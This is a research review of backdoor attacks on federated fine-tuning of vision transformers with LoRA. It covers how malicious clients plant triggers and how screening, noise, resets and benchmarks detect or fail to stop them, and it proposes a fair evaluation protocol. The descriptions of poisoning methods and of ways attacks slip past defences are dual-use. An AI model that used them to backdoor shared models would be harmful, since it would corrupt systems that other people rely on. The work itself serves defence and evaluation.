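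Chen and colleagues report no run without malicious clients, so the false-alarm rate when no client is malicious is unknown. Over 1,500 rounds with ten clients each, a 2.3% rate would exclude about 350 honest updates, and an 11.6% rate would exclude more than 1,700. These might come mainly from clients with unusual data, whose images the global model would then learn poorly. An operator should measure the rate in a simulation without an attack and check whether the same clients are excluded repeatedly.

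According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces the ASR to below 10%, but the detailed results include exceptions. With three malicious clients and a trigger that gives the current year as 2024, FedGraph detected only 17% of malicious updates, and the ASR was 34%, slightly higher than without a defence.

The effect on ordinary performance is also hard to judge. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text, was 353 with FedGraph and above 100,000 with plain averaging and two other defences. Even 353 is very high for a modern language model, so these models may not have worked properly.

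FedGraph should need little computation on a vision transformer, because ten clients form only 45 pairs and the adapters are small. However, it compares the changes to the LoRA parameters, not the resulting changes to the weights. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that, on language models, a server that checks A and B separately can miss a harmful product. They recommend checking the product as well but warn that this takes extra computation. The addition can be small at low ranks, because the server can calculate the cosine similarity of two product changes from 2r × 2r matrices.

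### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one client can influence the result. The server clips each update, sums the clipped updates and adds random noise, so an observer can barely tell whether a particular client took part. Differential privacy is mainly meant to protect private data, but the limit also restricts a malicious client.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of adding noise against five backdoors. The standard version, with strong noise, reduced the ASR to 0% for all five, but the model then produced meaningless strings of characters. Such a model can't follow the attacker's instruction either, so the 0% doesn't show that noise can remove a backdoor from a working model. FLAME's milder noise left ASRs between 47% and 87%.

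A calculation for the ViT set-up shows why strong noise is so damaging in a small federation. In the usual method, the noise added to each parameter of the sum has a standard deviation of z · τ, where z is the noise multiplier. Chen and colleagues used 2.8. After division by m clients, the noise over P trained parameters has a total length of about

(z · τ / m) · √P

With τ = 1, ten clients and the 81,418 parameters trained at r = 2, the noise has a length of about 80, while the average of the clipped updates can't be longer than 1. With 1,000 clients per round, the noise would have a length of about 0.8. Full fine-tuning trains far more parameters, so the noise would be 32 times as long at the same settings.

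A small adapter therefore makes differential privacy more practical, but the method still suits a large network of phones better than a group of ten hospitals. With a small group, the operator would have to add much less noise and test how much protection remains.

### Stopping before the backdoor develops

The server can also limit the number of malicious updates it receives by training for fewer rounds. To stop early, it needs a target accuracy fixed in advance and trusted labelled images for testing the global model after each round. In the standard ViT set-up, the server receives an average of about six malicious updates if it stops after 12 rounds.

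The target accuracy for early stopping should not be set too high. Clean accuracy at r = 2 eventually settled around 97%, but an operator who keeps training past 95% to gain the last two points may reach the rounds in which the model learns the backdoor. Early stopping also offers little protection if the attacker already controls many clients.

Systems that train continuously can't stop training, but they can save old versions of the adapter and head. At r = 2, these take up 0.33 MB together, so saving them after each of 1,500 rounds requires less than 500 MB. Full fine-tuning would need over 500 GB. If the operator later learns when the attack began, the server can return to the last version saved before it. This discards what honest clients contributed since then, and it doesn't help if the attacker was there from the start.

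### Resetting a small part of the adapter at a time

Vuillod and colleagues designed their periodic reset to combine the slow injection at low ranks with faster forgetting. Every five rounds, the server returns 1% of the parameters in A and B to their PiSSA starting values, and the clients then retrain them. The server resets a different 1% each time, so it covers the whole adapter once in 500 rounds.

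They tested this at r = 2 with the 200-round baseline attack. With the reset, the backdoor disappeared within a few hundred rounds. Without it, the ASR was still above 60% when training ended at round 1,500. Clean accuracy differed by less than 0.5%. They report the same effect for DBA, Neurotoxin and A3FL.

The reset probably works in two ways. It removes some of the values that malicious clients helped to train, and it slightly damages the model's ordinary performance, so honest clients have something to relearn. Their larger gradients can then also change parameters that the server has not yet reset. To separate these effects, an evaluator could reset the chosen parameters to their values at the end of the attack instead of their starting values. If the backdoor still faded faster than without a reset, the extra honest training would be responsible.

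At 97% accuracy, a loss of 0.5% could raise the share of errors from 3% to 3.5%, an increase of a sixth. On a harder task, clients might not be able to repair the damage within five rounds. Vuillod and colleagues give results for only one reset rate, so an operator should try several on the actual task.

It is unclear exactly which parts of the matrices the method resets. The appendix describes the reset as 1% of the columns of A and 1% of the rows of B. In the paper's notation, A has r columns and B has r rows, so at r = 2 this would be 0.02 of a column. The original LoRA paper arranges the matrices the other way round, with 768 columns in A and 768 rows in B, so 1% would be seven or eight columns or rows. The appendix most likely means this arrangement, but that needs checking against the code, which should also show whether the resets begin in the first round or only after the attack.

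The initialisation affects how thoroughly each reset works. In the notation used here, each column of B controls one output of the adapted matrix. Under the standard initialisation, the server sets a chosen column back to zero, so the adapter no longer affects that output until clients retrain the column. Under PiSSA, the column returns to its original values, but these still multiply the current A. If A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices, the affected outputs differ from those of the pretrained model by the corresponding columns of

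(A − A₀) · B₀

Malicious changes to A can therefore still affect the model through the reset columns. LoRA's standard initialisation might allow a cleaner reset, but Vuillod and colleagues describe the method only with PiSSA.

The published procedure also does not reset the classification head. If part of the backdoor is in the head, it may survive even after the server resets the whole adapter. An operator could include the head in the reset or occasionally retrain it on trusted images.

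On an easy task such as EuroSAT, a complete restart may be the better response to a known intrusion. Without an attack, the r = 2 model reached 95% accuracy after 13 rounds. An operator who has excluded the malicious clients can therefore reset the whole adapter and head and have a usable model much sooner than with the periodic reset. The periodic reset is more useful when nobody knows whether an attack has happened, when the service can't tolerate a temporary loss of accuracy, or when clients no longer have the data the model learned from.

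### Attackers who return or adapt

Vuillod and colleagues tested the reset against malicious clients that left permanently after round 200. If malicious clients remain, they can retrain the backdoor between resets. In the standard set-up, the server resets only 1% of the adapter every five rounds, and about 2.5 malicious updates arrive between resets. The reset may then lower the ASR only slightly. Vuillod and colleagues present it as a way to shorten a backdoor's lifespan, not to prevent injection.

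When the ASR is low, the trigger no longer changes many predictions, but the model may still contain enough of the backdoor to relearn it quickly if the attacker returns. An evaluator can test this with two attack windows. After the first, training continues with resets until the ASR has stayed near its normal level for some time. The malicious clients then return with the same trigger, and the evaluator counts how many malicious updates it takes for the ASR to pass 95% again. As a control, the same clients attack a model of the same age that has never had a backdoor. If the previously attacked model needs fewer updates, the resets did not fully remove the backdoor.

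Attackers may also adapt to the defence. Chen and colleagues argue that evading FedGraph requires using fewer clients or less poisoned data, which weakens the attack. In their experiments, a single malicious client reached an average ASR of only about 10% under plain averaging, but training lasted no more than 20 rounds. In the ViT experiments, two malicious clients out of 100 also started slowly, yet at r = 2 they raised the ASR above 95% by round 186. An attacker can therefore make up for having few clients if the system trains for a long time.

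Neither Chen and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues continued training after removing the malicious clients, so their results don't show how long a backdoor lasts if a few malicious updates get past the screening. This matters most at low ranks, where a backdoor can last more than a thousand rounds after the attack ends. A test of a complete defence should therefore run clipping, screening and resets together for the system's full training period, against an attacker who knows all three rules. It should also include a run without an attacker, to measure how many honest updates the server excludes and how much the defences reduce accuracy.

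## Comparing attacks and defences fairly

The length of an attack, the number of malicious clients and the position of the trigger can change which attack or defence performs best in a test. Vuillod and colleagues tested the same four attacks on the same satellite images and got three different rankings, depending on the attack window and on whether the clients trained with LoRA.

### The same attacks in a different order

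With full fine-tuning and a window of 30 rounds, A3FL, which keeps adapting its trigger to the model, had the longest lifespan. DBA, which splits the trigger, and Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that honest clients change most, did slightly better than the plain red square after round 100. Vuillod and colleagues then extended only the window, to 200 rounds. A3FL lost its advantage, and DBA became particularly effective because it now had enough time to plant its pieces. With LoRA at r = 2 and the same 200 rounds, both DBA and Neurotoxin did worse than the red square.

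A3FL's backdoor reportedly seemed durable because the model learns it quickly. A fixed attack window stops all attacks in the same round, however long ago the model learned each backdoor. At r = 32, A3FL passes an ASR of 95% in round 18, while the red square does so in round 30. A 30-round window gives A3FL 12 more rounds to strengthen its backdoor after passing 95%, but gives the red square none. With a 200-round window, A3FL has 182 rounds left and the red square has 170, so the 12-round head start hardly matters.

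In an invented example, the length of the attack changes which of two backdoors lasts longer. Attack X starts to build up the target class's lead in round 10 and attack Y in round 25, each by one point per round. Honest training later removes 0.15 points of X's lead per round and 0.1 points of Y's. After a 30-round attack, X has a lead of 20 and lasts 133 honest rounds, while Y has a lead of 5 and lasts 50. After a 200-round attack, the leads are 190 and 175, and X lasts about 1,270 honest rounds to Y's 1,750. The shorter attack hides how much more slowly Y's lead shrinks, because X has had more time to build its lead.

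Fast injection may not fully explain why A3FL's backdoor lasts. The backdoor faded more slowly when A3FL prepared its trigger for future training, although the ASR was 100% at the end of the attack with or without this step. The step may have made the backdoor more durable, or it may only have made the backdoor stronger by the end of the attack, a difference that ASR can't measure once it reaches 100%.

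If an operator expects to detect an intrusion within 30 rounds, A3FL is still the most dangerous of the four attacks, whatever the reason. But the result from this short window does not show that A3FL's backdoor resists honest training better than the other three do.

### Extra attackers mistaken for a better technique

Attacks can also differ in how many clients they use. The DBA paper reported that a split trigger beats a complete one, but it compared four attackers using the split trigger with one using the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors, with a search that ran to November 2026, and found none that gave the complete trigger to the same attackers. Twelve of the 19 report no benign-only rounds, so they cannot support claims about persistence. Among the other seven, the longest stated run of benign-only rounds is 120. On the fully fine-tuned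 vision transformer, the red square's success rate stayed above 60% for about 130 benign-only rounds after a 200-round attack, so a 120-round test would have ended before it fell below that level.

The problem also affects work on defences. Lian and colleagues checked how 15 papers used DBA, and 11 of those papers were about defences. Only one of the 15 deliberately ran a complete-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, and it did not present this as a comparison with DBA. None measured whether single pieces of the trigger still worked.

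To separate the two effects, they ran three versions of each attack:

- one malicious client with the complete trigger
- four malicious clients with the complete trigger
- four malicious clients with one piece each

The second and third versions send the same number of malicious updates, based on the same number of poisoned images. The difference between the first two versions shows the effect of extra attackers, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of splitting. For each random seed, all versions use the same clients, data and sequence of selected clients. In the main setting, the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attack lasts 200 rounds, followed by 100 benign-only rounds. Each configuration has five seeds.

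Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 combinations of setting and measurement time, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest average gain was 83.4 points in tests with 14 attackers and 64.6 points in tests with four. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity for tuning.

That condition can change which attack appears stronger. Lian and colleagues first chose the number of local training passes by testing only the complete trigger. On two small convolutional networks, the split trigger then trailed by up to 56 points, because two passes were often too few for the model to learn the pieces. When they chose the best of two, four or six passes for each version, both used six, and the split trigger led by 0.8 to 8.7 points. Based on the first calibration alone, an evaluator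 would have wrongly concluded that splitting ruins the attack.

They also reproduced DBA's original image experiment, in which attackers send enlarged updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger retained 8.5 points more ASR than a single attacker who had sent one update, which matches the original claim. Four attackers with the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single attacker. One attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers with the complete trigger. DBA's reported advantage therefore came from sending more updates rather than from splitting the trigger.

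Lian and colleagues' study comprises 875 runs, including 365 that they added after seeing the main results and describe as exploratory. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, with patch triggers and FedAvg. They did not use transformers or LoRA. Only one of the 19 reviewed studies lists a vision transformer among its models.

The effect of the budget probably still carries over to vision transformers. In the vision transformer tested, the time to learn the backdoor also depended mainly on how many malicious updates arrived. The effect of splitting is less certain to carry over, because it varied in size and direction even among these convolutional networks.

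### The position of the trigger pieces

DBA's usual trigger is four short bars close together in one corner of the image. Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners. The table shows the split trigger's lead over the complete trigger, in points, with the same attackers.

| Model and images | Close together, end of attack | Close together, 100 honest rounds later | Four corners, end of attack | Four corners, 100 honest rounds later |
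|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.6 | −9.6 | +7.1 | +16.6 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | −5.7 | −16.5 | +5.8 | +10.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 in grey | −1.2 | −7.0 | +6.8 | +18.5 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | −1.2 | −1.3 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

In the corner layout, the split trigger beat the complete trigger in every seed of these four settings. On ResNet-18, moving the bars to this layout raised ASR after 100 honest rounds by 28.5 points for the split trigger but by only 2.3 for the complete trigger. The move changed both the distance between the bars and how close they are to the edges, so this test cannot separate the two effects.

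The ViT experiments used the layout that is weakest here, with four adjacent pieces forming one red square. If the client paints the square at full resolution, all four pieces lie in the first of the 196 image patches. Pieces in the four corners of the image would fall into four different patches, and attention would have to combine them. This could make a split trigger stronger or weaker on a vision transformer, so DBA's poor result at r = 2 applies only to adjacent pieces.

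Split training also produces several triggers that each work to some extent. In 19 of the 60 models that Lian and colleagues trained on pieces in the main experiment, one piece alone reached an ASR of 80%, but no piece did so in models trained on the complete trigger. The backdoor lasted longer when the pieces overlapped. When each attacker used two of the four bars instead of one, the CIFAR-10 models kept 10 to 14 points more ASR after 100 honest rounds.

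Layout also affected one of the repairs, Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from a finished model and then retrains the model to ignore it. On ResNet-18, the corner-split backdoor still had an ASR of 58.4% after this repair, and the complete trigger in the same layout had an ASR of 35.4%. When the bars were close together, the repair reduced the split backdoor's ASR to 11.7%. If a defence is tested only on the usual layout, its reported success could therefore depend on where the attacker put the bars. No model still responded to a piece of the trigger after it had stopped responding to the complete trigger, but an evaluator can know this only by testing the pieces.

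### What a standard benchmark settles, and what it leaves open

Common settings make results from different papers easier to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with 14 attacks and 17 defences. In the main tests, a tenth of the clients are malicious and the server selects them at random. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds with only benign clients. The benchmark measures the backdoor's lifespan from the end of the attack, using a threshold of 50%. The image models are ResNet-18 and LeNet, a small network for handwriting, so the results do not cover vision transformers either.

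The table gives results under plain averaging. The ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A lifespan of 299 means the ASR was still above 50% when the run ended. The edge-case attack uses unusual images instead of an added mark, and IBA trains a generator that produces the trigger.

| Attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Lifespan, CIFAR-10 | ASR, FEMNIST (handwriting) | Lifespan, FEMNIST |
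|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| DBA | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A3FL performed much better than the fixed patch on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues attribute the FEMNIST result to the dataset's small grey images, which leave little room to optimise a trigger. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the dataset, even when everything else is standard.

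DBA's lifespan is zero on CIFAR-10 because its ASR peaked at 46.1%, below the threshold, not because the model forgot the backdoor quickly. Dao and colleagues blame random selection, under which the attackers no longer take part in the same rounds. They found DBA stronger when they forced the attackers to participate together. Paired runs by Lian and colleagues partly support this explanation. On VGG-11, forcing all four attackers into every round reduced the split trigger's deficit at the end of the attack from 5.7 points to 0.4, but after 100 honest rounds the split trigger still trailed by 7.7 points.

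Optimised triggers such as IBA's reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the malicious clients had poisoned anything. The ASR of such a trigger may never fall below a 50% threshold, even if honest training removes the backdoor completely. Its lifespan therefore means little without the control test on an unattacked model.

The effect of the server's learning rate, which scales the combined update, can be mistaken for the effect of a defence. Dao and colleagues show that a higher rate speeds up both the injection and the forgetting of a fixed patch. They set the rate to 0.1 for all defences that use one. In their CIFAR-10 results, the fixed patch's success rate peaked at 70.5% under plain averaging and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack. Under three defences that change how the server combines updates (Median, Trimmed Mean and FoolsGold), it peaked at 91% to nearly 100%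 but stayed above 50% for only 6 to 30 rounds.

A higher learning rate would produce this pattern. If these three methods apply the combined update at full strength, the table is partly a comparison of learning rates. The published code should show whether they do. In a comparison of LoRA ranks, the effect of update strength could hide the effect of rank or be mistaken for it, since rank also slows learning and forgetting together.

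A comparison can also be unfair because one defence uses more information than the others. Dao and colleagues rate a version of Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another, as the best detector. But they set it to exclude exactly as many updates as are malicious in each round, a number that a real operator does not have. Its precision and recall are therefore always equal (83.0% for the fixed patch), and it cannot raise a false alarm in a clean round.

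Summaries can also understate how well a defence worked. Dao and colleagues write that optimised triggers defeat all detectors, but in their table BackdoorIndicator reduced A3FL's ASR to 17.2%. Its precision was only 12.9%, however, so about seven in eight of the updates it excluded came from honest clients.

Programming errors can change results as much as any setting. Dao and colleagues report that A3FL's official code allows pixel values from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and that the attack weakened significantly when they corrected this. The wider range may be valid, depending on how the code scales its images, because a common method produces values from about −2 to 2. An evaluator can check by converting the final trigger back into an ordinary image file and testing the attack with it.

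Lian and colleagues found that their first version had wrongly passed the running averages of ResNet's normalisation layers through the defences as if they were trained weights. After they corrected this, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to 60%. ViT-Base keeps no such averages, so this error cannot occur there.

### What corner patches leave untested

Nearly all the results so far use artificial marks as triggers. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, instead use triggers that fit the scene. They used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces and a small blue cap above stop signs. The malicious clients relabelled all the edited faces as having black hair, and the edited stop signs as a different traffic sign.

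The SABLE attack adds two goals to ordinary poisoned training. It pushes apart the model's internal features for the edited and unedited versions of an image, and it keeps the client's parameters close to the global model's. The baseline is a simpler attack without these additions. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The table shows the results with Multi-Krum as the defence.

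| Task and model | ASR, simple attack | ASR, SABLE | Clean accuracy, simple attack | Clean accuracy, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | 52.1% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | 79.1% | 94.5% | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 63.4% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 92.5% |

SABLE got past the defence more often than the simple attack in all three cases, but clean accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower in two of them. An operator might notice such a drop, so the higher attack success rate alone overstates SABLE's advantage.

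Herath and colleagues argue that testing with patches alone can make a defence look too robust. Their experiments show that natural triggers can survive several defences, but not that patches would have been easier to stop, because both attacks use the edited images. The differences in the table come from how the malicious clients train. Those clients were present until the end, so the study does not measure how long the backdoor lasts after they leave.

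Natural triggers may differ most from patches in how long the backdoor persists. No honest client has satellite images with a red square, so honest training never directly counteracts a backdoor that uses one. But honest clients may well have correctly labelled photographs of blond people in sunglasses. Training on these images counteracts the backdoor, so a backdoor with a natural trigger could fade much faster. This difference disappears if the chosen object is rare in honest data.

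Cropping a narrow border off every image also removes a corner patch before the image reaches the model, but leaves sunglasses in place. A defence that happens to crop images could therefore perform very well against the standard trigger without offering any protection against a natural one.

A test on EuroSAT could replace the red square with a small object that plausibly occurs in satellite images, such as a hall with a blue roof. The evaluator would use the same malicious clients, poisoned images and training procedure for both triggers. In separate runs, 0%, 1% or 5% of the honest images would contain such a hall and keep their correct labels. The difference in the backdoor's lifespan would show how much of a patch's persistence depends on its absence from honest data.

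### Equal ASR is not equal injection

Comparing attacks with equal budgets shows what an attacker can achieve with given resources. Measuring how well a model retains a backdoor requires starting the benign-only rounds with equally developed backdoors, and ASR is a poor guide to how developed a backdoor is. In the reproduction of DBA's original experiment, the split trigger's ASR was 1.8 points higher than the complete trigger's immediately after the attack, but 12.8 points lower after 100 benign-only rounds.

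The ASR also saturates near 100%, which hides any further injection. In the 200-round attack, r = 32 had 170 rounds left after passing 95%, which added roughly 85 malicious updates, while r = 2 had 147 rounds left, which added roughly 74. Equalising the injection would therefore probably widen the gap between the ranks, so the published result, if anything, understates how much longer a backdoor lasts at a low rank. After a 30-round attack, unequal injection instead favours the higher ranks.

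Ending each attack a fixed number of malicious updates after the ASR passes 95%, as suggested earlier, is only an approximation, because an update may strengthen the backdoor more at one rank than at another. The margin is a more direct measure. If z_c(x) is the model's score for class c on a marked image x, and y* is the target class, the margin is

m(x) = z_y*(x) − max z_c(x), with the maximum over all classes c other than y*

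The ASR is the share of marked images with a positive margin. If a ten-class model gives the nine non-target classes equal scores, margins of 3, 6 and 9 correspond to target-class probabilities of about 69%, 98% and 99.9%, and to training losses of 0.37, 0.02 and 0.001. The ASR is 100% in all three cases. The loss distinguishes the first two well but is hard to read near zero, where the margin still shows a clear difference.

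When lifespan is measured with a 60% threshold, the most useful value to match is the 40th percentile of the margins. As long as this percentile is positive, at least 60% of the marked images are classified as the target class. The average margin could be misleading, because a few images with large margins can raise it while many others are close to zero.

Scores can differ in scale between models, so the evaluator should divide this percentile by the median margin of ordinary test images from the target class. At each rank, the attack continues until this ratio, averaged over ten rounds, first reaches a fixed level such as one half, and then the benign-only rounds start. Clean accuracy and the loss on ordinary images should also be similar across models at that point. Otherwise honest clients have more left to learn in one model than in another, and their larger updates could erase the backdoor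 faster.

### A protocol for comparisons

The following steps avoid the problems above.

1. **Fix the delivered budget.** Use the same data split and the same sequence of selected clients for all attacks with a given seed. Report how many malicious updates arrived and how many poisoned images they used. Also state whether the malicious clients share data, because Dao and colleagues found that this changes how well Neurotoxin works.
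2. **Include a baseline with the same attackers.** These clients use the complete, fixed trigger in the same position. For a split trigger, also test the single pieces. For an optimised trigger, test its final form on a model without any attack.
3. **Tune every version equally.** Give each attack and each rank the same number of trials to find its learning rate and local training passes. Choose the honest clients' settings by clean accuracy alone, before any attack. Keep the server's learning rate fixed, and record how often clipping shortens updates at each rank.
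4. **Use several attack windows.** For the standard ViT set-up, 30, 80 and 200 rounds would cover both sides of the point where the order of the ranks seems to reverse. A single 200-round attack is enough for each seed. The evaluator saves the model after rounds 30 and 80 and continues each copy with honest clients only. A fourth run should end when the injection matches across versions.
5. **Count the lifespan from the last malicious update.** With 5 malicious clients among 100, this update arrives on average 1.4 rounds before the end of the window. With only two, the average is 4.2 rounds, and in a large phone network it can be hundreds. Continue until the ASR has stayed close to that of a model without an attack, and report when it fell below a low level such as 15% as well as 60%.
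6. **Report clean accuracy from the same round as each ASR.** For a defence, add the share of honest updates that it excluded, including in a run without attackers.
7. **Repeat the comparison and give intervals.** Use at least six seeds. Lian and colleagues point out that five results in the same direction correspond to a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. Six lower it to about 0.03.

Suppose one attack outlasts another by 40, 60, 85, 95, 120 and 140 rounds in six paired runs. The average is 90 rounds, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 51 to 129. A report should also list the individual values, because some attacks either work or fail completely. On MNIST, one split attack had an average attack success rate of 36% with a standard deviation of 49 points, so hardly any runs were close to the average.

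If a run's ASR is still above the threshold when training stops, the evaluator can either continue the run or compare the ASR of all versions after the same number of honest rounds.

To compare defences fairly, the evaluator also has to give them the same information. If one defence receives the true number of malicious clients, the others should receive it too, or the evaluator should replace it with an estimate that is sometimes wrong.

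### Applying it to a published ranking

Vuillod and colleagues state that at r = 2, with a 200-round window, DBA and Neurotoxin do worse than the red square in both convergence time and lifespan. Their table contradicts the claim about convergence time. The ASR passed 95% after 51 rounds with DBA, 52 with Neurotoxin and 53 with the red square. These differences are too small to rank the attacks, but they do not show the red square converging faster. The curves may differ at other levels of ASR.

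The lifespan comparison meets some of the conditions. All three attacks use five malicious clients that poison a quarter of their data, which gives them the common baseline that the 19 reviewed studies lack. Clean accuracy stayed at about 97%. The experiments also cover two window lengths, although DBA's curves suggest that even 200 rounds were too few for that attack.

Other conditions for a fair comparison are also missing. The attacks have the same nominal budget, but the number of malicious updates the server received could differ by chance. All attacks use the same learning rate and two local passes, although the experiments on small convolutional networks showed that too few passes can badly disadvantage an attack with a split trigger. Neurotoxin's exclusion of 5% of the weights may not suit an adapter with so few parameters.

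The largest weakness is the lack of repeated runs. At r = 2, doubling the poisoned data appeared to shorten the red square's lifespan by more than 300 rounds, so a gap of similar size between two attacks could also be chance.

Independent tests by Lian and colleagues provide some support for the result on Neurotoxin. When a single attacker used the method, it did not outperform plain poisoning on any of six combinations of model and dataset. On ResNet-18, its ASR was 8.3 points lower than plain poisoning's at the end of the attack and 3.8 points lower after 100 honest rounds. Lian and colleagues caution that their version may be weaker than the carefully tuned original.

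In single runs without separate tuning, neither DBA with adjacent pieces nor Neurotoxin outlasted the red square at r = 2. More elaborate attacks are not necessarily harder to remove, so an operator using a low rank needs a defence that also works against the plain red square.

A proper ranking would need five versions: the red square, Neurotoxin, DBA with adjacent pieces, DBA with pieces in the corners, and the complete trigger in the corners. With six seeds each, that makes 30 runs. A first test could use only the 200-round window, followed by 500 honest rounds, and compare the ASR and the margins at the end. The 30 runs would then take 21,000 rounds of training after tuning, as many as 14 of the published 1,500-round runs.
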